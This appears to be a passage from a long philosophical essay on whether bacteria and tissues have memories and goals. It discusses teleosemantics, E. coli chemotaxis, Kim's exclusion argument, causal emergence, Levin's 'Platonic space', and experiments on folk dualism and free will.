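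Ruth Millikan, who explained purposes through selection history, chose between these answers by looking at how an organism uses the signal. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with monkeys' alarm calls. The monkeys that hear a call, its "consumers", run into the trees if it is the leopard call and look up if it is the eagle call. Each call is true when the listeners' response would help them survive. A call that sends them into the trees therefore means that there is a leopard, even if a shadow startled the caller.

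The producer and the consumer of a representation can also be parts of one organism. DeLancey points out in *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* that oxygen does not turn the magnetosomes. But their function is to help the bacterium move away from oxygen, so by Millikan's standard they represent the direction of safer water, and the bar magnet makes them misrepresent it. L'Hôte (2009) considers this ability to explain error the main advantage of theories based on evolutionary function.

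### Mistaken or unlucky

For *E. coli*, the equivalent of the bar magnet is methyl-aspartate, a slightly altered form of aspartate that binds to the same receptor. The cells swim towards it but cannot digest it. Researchers often use it because the cells don't change the gradient by eating it.

In Dretske's original theory, the cell in the laboratory is unlucky but makes no error. When both chemicals might be present, the receptor's state does not carry the information that aspartate is present. At most, it carries the information that a molecule that fits the receptor is present, which is true. Where methyl-aspartate never occurs, Dretske could ignore that possibility, and the same receptor could carry information about aspartate.

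On Millikan's account, a bacterium that swims up a gradient of methyl-aspartate, which it cannot use as food, is mistaken. Its receptors and CheA produce a signal, and its motors respond by making the cell tumble less often. This response helped the cell's ancestors because it usually took them to food, so the signal means roughly that there is more food ahead, which is false in this case. The exact meaning depends on a history that biologists know only in part. If aspartate mattered to the ancestors mainly as a sign of other nutrients nearby, the signal could be true in a dish that contained those nutrients.

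This kind of mistake differs from a malfunction because every part of the cell in methyl-aspartate works normally, unlike in a mutant without CheA. It also differs from most human mistakes. A person who mistakes a glass of clear vinegar for water stops drinking at the first taste, but the aspartate receptor cannot detect whether the cell has digested what it found, so the cell can repeat the error indefinitely.

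"Mistaken" is a reasonable word for the signal if one accepts Millikan's theory, but it describes the cell's ancestry more than anything the cell is doing now. An identical cell that formed by chance would swim the same way without being right or wrong. Calling the signal mistaken does suggest that bacteria living for many generations with methyl-aspartate and no aspartate should tend to lose the response, but ordinary evolutionary theory predicts this too.

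### Critics who accept that minds are physical

Many philosophers set a higher standard than Millikan's, but some of the best known would agree that brains are physical. Searle's answer to whether a machine could think was "We are precisely such machines." He thought the brain produces understanding through its chemistry, and that whether a different chemistry could do the same is an empirical question.

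Jerry Fodor defended beliefs and desires "within a physicalist framework", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor*. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Origins of Objectivity*, Tyler Burge accepts a physiological continuum from amoebae to human vision but thinks there is a real division along it. Fred Adams explains thought through natural causes and information, and Max Bennett and Peter Hacker reject the idea of an immaterial mind. The parity argument therefore doesn't refute any of them. They deny that cells know things because they think cells lack some feature that certain other physical systems have.

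### Fodor and the crumpled shirt

Fodor's 1986 paper *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations* replied to the worry that if people have mental representations, so must thermostats and paper clips. *Semantic Properties and the Computational Model of Mind* (Campbell, 1990) sets out his argument. Scientific laws cover properties such as weight and chemical composition, but not properties such as being a crumpled shirt, because crumpled shirts have no particular physical feature in common. Yet a man may see a crumpled shirt and iron it because it is crumpled. Since no law directly connects crumpled shirts with ironing, Fodor thought a mental state must connect them. The man detects shapes and colours, infers that he is looking at a crumpled shirt, and acts on that. A paramecium responds only to properties that appear in laws, so its behaviour does not require a representation.

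The methyl-aspartate result supports Fodor's view of bacteria. Being food is much like being a crumpled shirt, since sugars and amino acids have very different structures. If *E. coli* responded to food as such, it might pass his test. But it also climbs towards something that fits the receptor and isn't food. (A person may reach for a wax apple, but can use other evidence to find out what it is.)

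Campbell's best reply is that the test is circular. Whenever someone responds to a crumpled shirt, they are also responding to light from its folds, and on Fodor's own account that light is enough to cause the mental state. We can't know that the shirt's being crumpled also matters unless we already know that the person represents it as crumpled, which is what the test was supposed to show. This is a serious problem for Fodor's criterion. But *E. coli*'s response to aspartate depends on one kind of receptor, which still makes it very different from a response that can draw on almost any clue.

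### Burge on perception

Burge (2026) argues in *Origins of perception* that perceptual states, unlike states that merely register information, have their own conditions of accuracy. Perception also involves keeping track of particular things and their attributes.

Vision shows why accuracy matters to Burge. A coin held close to the eye and a dinner plate across the room can produce images of the same size on the retina. The visual system normally responds to their real sizes, an ability called *perceptual constancy*, and psychologists explain some illusions by saying that the system has got the size wrong. Burge thinks that no explanation of a bacterium needs the notion of error. A biologist can say what binds to the receptor, what happens next and how this helped the cell's ancestors.

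Burge seems to be right about *E. coli*, because the cell responds to relative changes in attractant at its own surface and does not have to work out what distant object caused them. There are still good reasons to doubt that the boundary is sharp. Responding to relative changes gives the cell something like constancy, much as people see a page as white in both bright and dim light. The magnetosomes also have a use that concerns water some distance away. Burge's standard does not exclude every system without neurons, since an experiment could show that some other cell distinguishes a near, weak source from a distant, strong one when both have the same effect on its receptors.

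### Adams and the mark of the cognitive

Adams, often writing with Kenneth Aizawa, wants a *mark of the cognitive*, a feature that separates cognition from all other information processing. They propose that cognition uses representations whose meaning does not depend on anyone's interpretation. The words in a notebook fail this test because they mean something only through the people who write and read them. Adams argues that without such a mark, cognitive scientists cannot say what they study, which is much like Searle's complaint about livers.

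Brancazio and Meyer, in *Minimal Model Explanations of Cognition*, reply that this chooses an explanation before deciding what needs explaining. They follow Pamela Lyon, who compares cognition with respiration. Biologists define respiration by what it does for an organism, and can then study the very different ways organisms do it. They could study cognition the same way, and find out whether it always involves representations. Adams could answer that biologists agree on what respiration does, while Lyon herself says there is no agreement on the function of cognition.

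Not everything counts as cognitive on Brancazio and Meyer's approach. Engineers have made oil droplets that follow chemical gradients, somewhat as bacteria do, but Brancazio and Meyer found none of the essential features of cognition in the droplets' organisation or behaviour. If a droplet can follow a gradient without cognition, following a gradient is not enough to show cognition in *E. coli*. The case has to rest on what else the bacterium does, such as comparing the present with a record of the past to meet its own needs.

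### The whole creature and its parts

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Bennett and the philosopher Hacker argue that it makes no sense to say that a brain believes or decides something, because only a whole person or animal does. They call this mistake the *mereological fallacy*, from the Greek word for "part". People learn words like "know" and "see" by applying them to creatures that look, search, hesitate and answer questions. A brain does none of these things, so Bennett and Hacker think that "the brain knows" has no clear meaning, whatever neuroscientists discover.

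Bennett and Hacker's objection applies to claims that a receptor knows the concentration of aspartate or that a limb knows its proper shape, but not in the same way to claims about *E. coli*, because the bacterium is a whole organism. They could still say that its behaviour is too unlike a person's for the word "know" to apply.

Daniel Dennett answered that parts of a person can have simpler versions of the whole person's abilities. Saying that a chess program "knows" its queen is in danger, for example, helps an opponent predict its next move. In Dennett's view, researchers can find out whether similar language helps with brain regions by trying it. This is a good reply to the claim that such language never makes sense, since scientists often extend a word and make its new meaning clear as they go. But someone who says that a limb knows its shape should make that meaning clear by saying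 what the limb would do differently if it were wrong, and how anyone could tell.

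## Whether goals and memories cause anything the molecules do not

A critic can accept that *E. coli* has a memory, and even that the memory can be mistaken, but still think that it causes nothing. When a cell swimming up a gradient delays its next tumble, the attractant, the methyl groups, CheA and CheY together cause the delay. If they are enough to cause it, the memory seems to have nothing left to cause. This objection is narrower than "that's just physics", because the critic no longer denies that the memory exists. Its best-known version is the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's *exclusion argument*.

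### Kim's argument

Kim wrote about pains and beliefs, but the argument carries over to a bacterium:

1. Remembering a concentration is not the same property as having one particular arrangement of methyl groups, because a different arrangement could do the same job.
2. The memory depends on the molecules, so it cannot change unless something physical changes.
3. Some physical state of the cell is sufficient for the delay in tumbling.
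4. If a physical state is sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that depends on that state also causes the effect.
5. So the memory does not cause the delay.

Premise 4 is the *exclusion principle*. *Kim on Causal Exclusion 2* quotes Kim as saying that "there can be no more than a single sufficient cause" of an event, except in cases of overdetermination. A man's death is overdetermined if two bullets hit him at once and either would have killed him. The memory and the methyl groups are not independent in the way the two bullets are, because the cell could not have had the memory without some such physical state.

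One can avoid the conclusion by rejecting premise 1 and saying that this cell's memory is identical to its methylation. Kim favoured something similar for people. D. Gene Witmer, reviewing a later book by Kim, says that it treats mental properties as reducible to physical ones "via functional analysis", apart from the felt quality of experience. That means defining a memory by its job and finding what does that job in a given creature. In *E. coli* the job is to carry information about the earlier concentration into the timing of the next tumble, and the methyl groups do it. On this view the memory causes whatever the methyl groups cause, so a critic who fully accepts Kim's position has no reason to say that the memory causes nothing.

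### Intentions, genes and concentrations

People who keep premise 1 need another answer, and not only for bacteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* points out that the argument threatens every property that different physical states can produce. Suppose a woman raises her arm because she intends to hail a taxi. Slightly different activity in her neurons could have produced the same intention, so by premise 4 the actual activity raised her arm and the intention did nothing.

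The same problem arises for genes. Most amino acids have several codons, so many different DNA sequences would count as a gene for the same lactose-digesting enzyme. Premise 4 would treat one exact sequence as the only cause, so biologists could no longer say that having the gene causes a cell to make the enzyme.

The same objection applies to chemical explanations. The aspartate molecules in a drop of water can be in countless positions without changing the concentration. If only the exact positions cause anything, the concentration does not, and a critic can no longer explain the bacterium's behaviour by saying that the concentration rose.

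Some philosophers, including Jerry Fodor, find it reassuring that the exclusion argument would also apply to biological properties, since hardly anyone doubts that those have effects. Others reply that biology is not exempt, and that we still need to explain how any higher-level property could cause something. That demand is fair, because showing that an argument proves too much shows that it contains a mistake, but not where the mistake is. Still, because the argument applies to higher-level properties in general, it gives no reason to treat a cell's memory differently from a person's.

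### Causes in proportion to their effects

Stephen Yablo located the mistake in premise 4. He imagined a pigeon, trained to peck at red things and nothing else, that pecks at a crimson target. The target's crimson color was sufficient for the peck, but the pigeon would have pecked at a scarlet target too, so it seems to have pecked because the target was red, not because it was crimson. Yablo concluded that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, with enough detail to account for it and no more.

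List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turn this idea into a test. A property F makes a difference to an effect G if two things hold across all relevantly similar situations:

- whenever F is present, G is present;
- whenever F is absent, G is absent.

Being red meets both conditions. Being crimson fails the second, because a target that is not crimson may still be red, and having some colour fails the first, because the pigeon ignores blue.

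The philosopher James Woodward treats a cause as something one could change in order to change the outcome. His example comes from Richard Andersen's laboratory at Caltech, which recorded neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. A program used these recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. The program used each neuron's average firing rate, and many different sequences of firing give the same average. If the exact sequence had been slightly different, the monkey would still have had the same intention and reached for the same target. Under Woodward's account, then, the intention counts as a cause of the reach but the exact sequence does not, even though that sequence was sufficient for the action.

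In the bacterium, similarly, moving one methyl group from a receptor to an identical receptor nearby would leave the cell's total methylation the same and hardly change its chance of tumbling. Changing the total would change that chance. List and Menzies consider only effects that definitely happen, so for *E. coli* "G is present" has to be read as "G is more likely". The overall level of methylation is therefore a better candidate for the cause than the exact arrangement. But that level is still a chemical quantity, and the test shows only how much detail belongs in the cause, not whether to call it a memory.

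Sometimes the more detailed property is the cause. If a trainer had taught the pigeon to peck only at crimson, crimson would cause the pecking and red would not. List and Menzies call a causal relation *realisation-insensitive* if the effect would still occur under some small changes in the underlying details. They prove that in such cases the higher-level property is a cause and the detailed state is not, which is the opposite of Kim's conclusion. When every small change in the details would remove the effect, both can be causes. Researchers therefore have to find out for each system whether the exclusion principle holds.

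### Dependence and production

Kim's answer to this kind of reply was that a real cause produces its effect, and that production is a stronger relation than dependence. List and Menzies object that nobody has explained what production is. If producing an effect just means being reliably sufficient for it, then a man's taking a contraceptive pill produces his not becoming pregnant, which is absurd. But Kim need not accept that definition, and without it he can deny that the pill produces this result.

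The example of a soprano supports Kim better. She sings the word "shatter" and a glass breaks because of the note's pitch. If God had decided to keep the glass whole unless the word meant "shatter", the breaking would depend on the word's meaning, but the meaning still would not break the glass. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, examples like this have led some philosophers to suspect that mental properties only seem to cause what physical properties actually cause.

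The bacterium's memory seems to have a stronger claim to be a cause than the soprano's meaning, because the methylation that carries the memory acts directly on CheA, whereas the meaning plays no part in shaking the glass. Philosophers still disagree about the best reply to Kim. Beebee thinks Woodward's is the most promising. Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, agrees that Kim relies on a slanted idea of causation, but thinks List and Menzies put too much weight on whether a cause is sensitive to how it is realised.

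The physicist Carlo Rovelli accepts higher-level causes but doesn't think they add anything to the physics. *Physics, Determinism, and the Brain* (Ellis, 2020) reproduces an exchange between Ellis and Rovelli on this point. Rovelli says that smoking really does cause cancer, because "smoking" names a vast collection of microscopic states, many of which develop into states we call "a person with cancer". He also imagines two planets that look alike but have slightly different rules of chess. The games go differently, but only because the players remember different rules and so have different synapses.

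Ellis replies that a brain's microscopic state at one moment cannot determine what the brain does later, because new information keeps arriving and learning changes its connections. That is true if the brain is considered alone, but Rovelli had already said that the starting state must include the brain's surroundings. Ellis does not claim that anything in the brain breaks the laws of physics. Their disagreement is mostly about whether a changing context counts as a cause in its own right.

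Levin Lab uses the Game of Life as an example that leaves no room for a hidden extra force. The game is a grid of squares that turn on and off by a fixed rule. A *glider* is a small pattern that travels across the grid. The rule determines the state of every square without any reference to gliders, yet people who thought in terms of gliders used streams of them to build a working computer. Someone who knew only about squares could check each step of that computer but would have been unlikely to invent it.

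A memory never makes molecules move in a way that physics cannot account for. But a complete list of molecular movements can leave out which differences mattered to the outcome, and the memory may be one of those differences.

### Different channels, the same voltage

Levin's finding that different ion channels affect tissue growth in the same way at the same voltage gives the difference-making test something practical to do. Suppose that opening one kind of channel brings a patch of frog cells to a voltage at which they build an eye. Two comparisons would show whether the voltage or the channel makes the difference:

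| What researchers do | Result if voltage is the cause |
|---|---|
| Reach the same voltage with a different channel | An eye forms |
| Open the original channel but hold the voltage at its old value | No eye forms |

The second comparison matters because a channel might also affect cells in other ways, such as by letting in calcium, which is itself a signal. If both results hold, voltage passes the test but the particular channel does not.

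Levin Lab compares voltage with *Pax6*, a gene that can trigger the growth of an eye. In frog embryos, the gene seems to work only in one region near the front, while changes in voltage can produce eyes in almost any tissue, including the gut and the tail. Woodward noticed that people are more willing to call something a cause when its effect would still occur under different background conditions. Voltage seems to meet that standard better than *Pax6* does, because it can produce eyes in more kinds of tissue.

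This evidence supports voltage as a cause but not yet as a goal, since a signal can start the growth of an organ without recording its shape. Levin Lab itself says that some voltage signals, such as those for a tail or a leg, carry almost no detail and amount to an instruction to build whatever belongs there.

To show that a stored target makes the difference, researchers would have to do for the target what Levin did for voltage. They would need to store the same target in several physical ways and get the same anatomy each time, even from different starting points. The serotonin and dopamine drugs that give flatworms two heads might be a start, but these drugs and a change in voltage may just flip the same switch between head and tail.

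### Hoel's four states

Some researchers have tried to measure whether a higher-level description captures more causation than a detailed one. Levin Lab cites a 2013 paper by Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, as a reason not to explain everything at the lowest level. Their measure, *effective information*, describes how much a system's present state determines its next one. Imagine an experimenter who puts the system into each of its states equally often and records what happens next. Then

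EI = H(next state) − average H(next state, given the chosen state)

Here *H* is uncertainty in bits. If *n* outcomes are equally likely, H = log₂ n.

Hoel's simplest example has four states. From A, B or C, the system moves to A, B or C at random, with a probability of one third each. From D, it always stays at D. The calculation has three steps:

- Before learning which state the experimenter chose, all four next states are equally likely, so the uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.
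- If the choice was A, B or C, three next states remain possible, which leaves log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. If it was D, no uncertainty remains. The average is ¾ × 1.585 = 1.19 bits.
- The effective information is therefore 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

If we group A, B and C into a single state, X, then X always leads to X, and D always leads to D. An experimenter who chooses X and D equally often starts with 1 bit of uncertainty and ends with none, so the effective information is 1 bit. This is higher than for the detailed description, and Hoel calls the increase *causal emergence*. The grouped description can omit the randomness among A, B and C because it affects nothing outside the group.

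The obvious objection is that the experimenter has changed the experiment. Choosing among four states equally means choosing D a quarter of the time, while choosing between X and D equally means choosing D half the time. If D comes up equally often in both experiments (with A, B and C sharing the rest evenly), the advantage disappears:

| How often the experimenter chooses D | Detailed description | Grouped description |
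|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the time | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

This applies beyond the example. Once the choices are fixed, grouping states can never increase the information, because it only removes distinctions between them.

Equal weighting is a reasonable standard, as a defender can argue, because it tests every state in a description without favouring any. But redrawing the states changes what "every state" means. The grouping does help researchers plan experiments, since a researcher who knows that A, B and C behave alike will spend less time on them and learn more from each trial. Thinking about gliders has a similar benefit, but this benefit does not show that X has any causal power that A, B and C lack.

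Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin applied a related idea to memory in 2025. They found that conditioning a model gene network tended to increase its causal emergence. They measured this by how much better the network's future can be predicted from the network as a whole than from its molecules one at a time, rather than by effective information. Similarly, both halves of a combination are needed to tell whether it will open a safe.

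The finding suggests that learning can make a network more integrated, which would be a reason to study the whole network and not only its genes. It can't show that the whole does something beyond what the molecules do together, because the equations in these models represent only molecules. Testing whether greater emergence predicts which living cells can learn would be more informative.

### Patterns from outside physics

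None of this requires a cell to contain anything but physical parts. But *Ingressing Minds* (Levin, 2026) argues that non-physical patterns also shape living things. It calls the collection of these patterns "Platonic space", after Plato's view that ideal forms exist apart from matter, and says that the patterns enter, or "ingress" into, bodies and machines. *Platonic space* (Levin, 2025) introduced an earlier version of this idea and described it as "speculative, very much in flux".

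In *A short argument on Platonic Space*, Levin (2026) starts with mathematics. He points out that physical experiments do not reveal how the prime numbers are distributed, and that their distribution would be the same if the constants of nature had been different at the Big Bang. He also thinks that mathematicians discover such facts rather than invent them. Anyone who starts with a few assumptions about sets eventually arrives at the same exact value of the number *e*. Evolution can then exploit mathematical facts without having to create them.

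Many mathematicians would agree up to this point, but Levin goes much further. He proposes that the same space contains active patterns, including goals and ways of behaving, and that some of these are kinds of minds. A mind would then be related to its brain as mathematics is to physics. But the fixed value of *e* gives no reason to think that a goal exists in the same way. In Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Conversation with David Resnik 1*, Levin said it would be arbitrary to assume that only mathematicians get to explore the space, which is a reason to leave the possibility open but not to believe it.

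Levin's biological evidence comes from organisms that did not evolve in their present form. *Xenobots* are clusters of frog embryo cells that move on their own and can gather loose cells into heaps, which become new xenobots. *Anthrobots* are similar clusters of human airway cells, and in one experiment they stimulated damaged nerve tissue to regrow. Evolution normally explains an animal's features by what helped its ancestors, but the first xenobots had no xenobot ancestors. Levin asks where their abilities came from. He thinks that if they arose by accident as frogs evolved, evolutionary theory explains less than biologists suppose.

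An accident seems enough to explain some of these abilities. Frog embryos have skin cells with beating cilia, which normally move fluid over the body's surface. A loose ball of these cells will swim if the cilia keep beating. Selection explains why the cells have cilia, and ordinary mechanics explains why the ball swims. More elaborate behaviour may need a longer explanation, but a gap in cell biology's explanations is no more evidence for Platonic space than earlier gaps were for entelechy.

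### Whether a pattern can be a cause

Levin needs an account of causation that allows something non-physical to affect a body. *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness* gives two criteria for A to cause B: A gives the most insightful explanation of why B happened and not something else, and B would have been different if someone had changed A. Levin thinks Platonic patterns meet both.

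The first criterion is too broad. A builder with 17 square tiles cannot lay them all in a rectangle more than one tile wide. The best explanation is that 17 is prime, but the fact that 17 is prime does not physically act on the tiles.

The second criterion is close to Woodward's, and mathematical facts seem to fail it. Researchers can change a tissue's voltage and see what grows, but, as Levin himself stresses, no one can change the value of *e*. A researcher could perhaps change which pattern enters a body, but only by changing the body, and that physical change would be enough to account for the difference.

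Kim's argument is also a bigger problem for Platonic patterns than for ordinary memories. A bacterium's memory consists in the state of its molecules, so the memory and the molecules need not be rival causes of a tumble. A non-physical pattern does not consist of anything in the cell. If the cell's physical state and surroundings are sufficient for what it does, there is nothing left for the pattern to cause. If they are not sufficient, molecules should at some point depart from what physics predicts. Levin said on the podcast that he did not think his view entailed "anything that breaks physics".

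### The reception

*Does Behavior Emerge From Beyond the Physical World?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) quotes Levin as saying that, of all his unpopular positions, this one "has by far generated the most pushback". *Разум существует за пределами материи* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Sara Walker, a physicist and biologist who used to collaborate with Levin, prefers an evolutionary explanation. Unusual conditions may switch on genes that cells inherited from distant ancestors, and new combinations of active genes may give the cells new abilities. Biologists can test this by finding out which genes xenobots use and how old those genes are.

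Walker and Levin also disagree about simple computer programs. Levin and his colleagues studied bubble sort, which sorts a list by comparing neighbouring numbers and swapping any that are out of order. When some of the numbers could not move, the list sometimes became less ordered for a while before it improved. Levin compares this behaviour, which nobody had programmed, to giving up an immediate reward for a later one. Walker answers that simple instructions often have unexpected results when a program repeats them in changing conditions, and that a programmer's surprise is not evidence of an outside source.

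Levin chose such programs because researchers can see every step and count what they put in, and he hopes to measure whether more comes out. But researchers can also see that the instructions account for every step. Both sides expect short rules to have rich consequences, so finding more such consequences would not favour Levin's explanation.

*Constraint, Not Ingression*, a blog essay from May 2026, criticises the preprint on similar grounds. It attributes Levin's examples to physical constraints that act alike on different materials, and describes mathematics as a powerful formal system, "not an ontological realm with causal force". *Patterns Are Not Puppeteers* (2025), also from a blog, takes the revival of Platonic ideas in biology more seriously, but its title rejects the idea that patterns control a body the way a puppeteer controls a puppet.

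On the podcast, even Resnik, who wrote *Mind Everywhere* with Levin, suggested a less demanding version in which the universe itself has a mathematical structure. The patterns would be real and exist before any organism, which Resnik thought was what Levin most needed. Levin preferred to say that physical facts do not settle all the facts. He admitted he could not disprove the view that such regularities are simply true of our world, though he found it "defeatist".

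### Physics underneath

The Levin Lab website says of biological processes that "it's never going to be magic, it's always physics underneath", but it also defines Platonic space as a non-physical space that affects physical events. The two statements are compatible if the patterns in that space only limit what physics can do, as the primeness of 17 limits the builder. Every step in a cell would then look like chemistry, as Levin says it does. The statements are much harder to reconcile if a pattern is an active mind that influences a particular body. Levin acknowledges that his model is dualist, and that such models are out of favour in physics, biology and computer science.

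The parity argument does not depend on any of this, because it relies only on brains being physical too. Levin agrees that the case for goals in tissues is independent of his Platonism. He told Resnik that goal-directedness in growing tissues does not by itself support a Platonic view, and that a more traditional account, in which cells reduce their distance from a set point, would be enough to explain it.

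Adding Platonic space could even weaken the parity argument. If people have a non-physical ingredient, a critic can say that brains receive it and bacteria do not. Levin would answer that the patterns also enter cells and simple machines, but he would then need evidence of them in each case, and they are much harder to detect than a chemical mark such as a methyl group.

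## Why audiences resist the idea

Levin thinks people who call a cell's behaviour "just physics" often have reasons that have little to do with cells. He is describing his own critics, though, and many of them would disagree with his explanations.

According to Levin Lab, one reason audiences resist the idea is that people have sorted everything into two categories, "mind like a human's" or "mere physics". A bacterium plainly does not have a human mind, so it has to go in the second. Levin adds that a few hundred years ago it would have seemed a mistake to apply the same laws to falling objects and to planets. This shows that categories can change, but physicists gave up that division because one set of laws accurately predicted both kinds of motion, and Levin would need similar results.

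He also thinks that people recognise intelligence mainly as movement through space, because our senses look outward. If we could feel our organs at work, he says, we would easily see what the pancreas does as intelligent behaviour. This might explain why a regrowing limb seems less purposeful than a dog, but not why people resist claims about *E. coli* or *Paramecium*, which can be seen swimming under a microscope. And immunologists talk about immune memory without controversy, although hardly anyone sees it at work.

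Levin's third explanation is that people expect a real mind to have magic beneath it, which he traces to "quasi-religious assumptions" about humans. He also accuses critics of moving the goalposts, much as some people decide that whatever a machine can now do was never real intelligence.

Levin reports that two groups of biologists object to his work for opposite reasons. Molecular biologists tend to like his engineering metaphors, but worry about applying mental words to things that mechanisms already explain well. Organicists like finding minds in unexpected places, but want a sharp line between living things and machines, and fear that an engineering approach will diminish the moral worth of life. These opposite objections suggest that no single explanation covers all of his critics, though they don't make Levin right. The belief that a cell is just chemistry can't explain why organicists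 object, and a wish to find magic in the brain can't explain the objections of molecular biologists who are happy to call it a mechanism.

Levin also says that estimating another system's intelligence is like taking an IQ test, because noticing intelligence takes intelligence. This comparison makes critics too easy to dismiss, since anyone who sees no mind in a tissue can be told they failed the test. An observer can also fail by seeing intelligence where there is none.

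### Tacit dualism

Psychologists can test whether people expect minds to be non-physical. In *Are You a Closet Dualist?*, Berent and Sansiveri (2025) used a timed sorting task to look for *dualism*, the view that the mind is separate from the body, in people who might deny holding it. A word such as "hand" or "idea" appeared below a pair of labels, such as *mind* and *airy*. Participants pressed one key if the word fitted either label and another if it fitted neither. People who associate two labels should sort words faster and more accurately when those labels are paired.

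The five experiments had 236 participants, most of them students. In the first two, with 32 people each, participants did better when *body* appeared with *object* than with *stuff*, but the choice made no difference for *mind*. In the other three, which compared *solid* with *airy*, *solid* helped people sort words for the body and *airy* helped them sort words for the mind. In the largest experiment, with 80 people, this pattern accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation in accuracy and 27 per cent of the variation in speed that other factors left unexplained.

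In the last two experiments, participants also rated statements about the mind and the afterlife from 1 to 5, with higher scores indicating dualism. Berent and Sansiveri separately analyzed those who scored below the neutral 3 on both topics, 16 people in one experiment and 28 in the other. These participants were also more accurate when *mind* appeared with *airy*.

Berent and Sansiveri call the group of 16 "staunch" physicalists, which seems too strong. The 16 averaged 2.65 on the statements about mind and body, and the 28 averaged 2.77, so many of them may have been close to undecided. A biologist who is sure the mind is physical might respond differently.

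Another possible explanation is that the task measures how people think about abstract things in general. The mind words in these experiments were "knowledge", "belief", "idea" and "opinion", and the airy words were "wind", "fume", "smoke" and "steam". Prices and laws are as intangible as opinions, and people are not dualists about prices. This explanation would be right if *airy* also helped people sort words like "price".

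Berent and Sansiveri review earlier research which found that trained clinicians tend to assume psychotherapy will help a patient less if the disorder has a biological origin. These clinicians treat the biological explanation as a competitor to the psychological one, as do people who conclude from a cell's chemistry that it has no memory.

### Mechanism and responsibility

The philosopher Eddy Nahmias has found a similar pattern in judgements about free will. In *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility* (2006), he asked students to imagine the Ertans, who live on another planet and behave much as we do. Some students read that chemical reactions and neural processes in the Ertans' brains completely cause everything they do. Others read that the Ertans' thoughts, desires and plans completely cause it. In both stories, these causes had earlier causes, going back to the Ertans' genes and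 environment or upbringing.

| What causes the Ertans' actions | Students who said they have free will | Students who said they deserve credit or blame |
|---|---|---|
| Brain chemistry | 18% | 19% |
| Thoughts, desires and plans | 72% | 77% |

Nahmias analysed answers from only 49 students, so the percentages are rough, but the difference is large. He found the same contrast in a 2007 study with Coates and Kvaran. His summary in *Is Free Will an Illusion?* is that most people thought complete causation by psychological states left room for free will and responsibility, whereas most thought complete causation by neural and chemical states threatened them.

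Nahmias attributes this to *bypassing*. People who hear only about neurons conclude that thoughts and desires make no difference to what someone does, although the description they heard doesn't include that claim. People who hear only about methyl groups may likewise conclude that a bacterium's memory does nothing. Their conclusion is close to that of Kim's exclusion argument, but they seem to reach it without any argument.

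Nahmias excluded students who failed a check that they had understood and accepted the story. About a third of those who read the chemical version failed, and three quarters of these said the Ertans had free will. Many explained that the Ertans are like us, and that brain chemistry and genes cannot explain everything we do. These students do seem to expect something more than physics, as Levin says.

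Some people do not resist the idea. *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will* describes a study in which participants read about brain-imaging technology that could predict a person's decisions. Most of them did not say that such technology was impossible or that it would rule out free will.

The way a scientist presents a mechanism also matters. In a pilot study, Nahmias gave 152 people a report of an imaginary experiment in which a scanner predicted which psychology course a student would choose. One group read a headline calling free will an illusion, and a comment from the scientist comparing conscious experience to watching a play. The other group read a headline saying that neuroscientists had discovered how free will works. In the first group, 63 per cent thought the experiment gave evidence against free will, compared with 16 per cent in the second. Biologists who find the molecules behind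 a cell's behaviour can likewise announce either that it is just chemistry or that they have found out how the cell remembers.

### The appeal of lower-level explanations

People may also say "just chemistry" because they find chemistry satisfying. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016), in *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, asked people to judge explanations of scientific findings. Some explanations included irrelevant information from a more basic science. For example, someone explaining why leaves turn red might add that leaves contain carbon, which is true but doesn't explain the colour. People preferred the explanations with the extra information, according to Ammerman's report for the University of Pennsylvania.

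Researchers first found the effect in explanations of psychology that included irrelevant neuroscience. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, tested whether the explanations' length could account for it. In a study of 322 people, longer explanations were more satisfying, but neuroscience also increased satisfaction independently of length.

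Berent and Sansiveri attribute the appeal of neuroscience to dualism, since a brain scan might seem to give an immaterial mind a physical basis. But dualism is probably not the only cause, because the effect also occurs where no mind is involved. *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019) gives the example of people being drawn to explanations of biology that mention chemistry.

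This could make a list of a cell's molecules feel like a complete explanation, so that the word "memory" seems to add nothing. But the connection is indirect, because someone can enjoy hearing about methyl groups and still think that the cell remembers. The methyl groups are also relevant to what the cell does, unlike the carbon in the leaves.

None of these experiments asked people whether a cell remembers. Researchers could test this by describing how *Stentor* changes its response to repeated irritation and telling only half the participants which molecules are responsible. Other participants would read about a dog that learns to avoid something, with or without the mechanism. If learning the mechanism made people less willing to credit the dog and the cell with memory, and by the same amount, they would be treating mechanism as an alternative to mind in general, as Levin suspects. If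 it changed their minds only about the cell, they would need some other reason, such as a belief that a cell has the wrong kind of mechanism.

### Real magic

In *Explaining the "Magic" of Consciousness* (2003), Daniel Dennett compares resistance to explanations of the mind with the way people think about stage magic. He borrows a story from Lee Siegel, who wrote a book about magic in India. When Siegel mentioned the book, people asked whether it was about real magic, by which they meant miracles. Siegel answered that it was about conjuring tricks, and remarked that the magic "that can actually be done, is not real magic".

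Dennett thought that many people reason about consciousness in this way. He quoted the writer Robert Wright, who said that the more Dennett explained what it meant for consciousness to be identical to brain states, the more he seemed to be saying that consciousness does not exist. The comparison fits anyone who counts a memory as real only if no mechanism could produce it, though Dennett was not discussing memory in cells.

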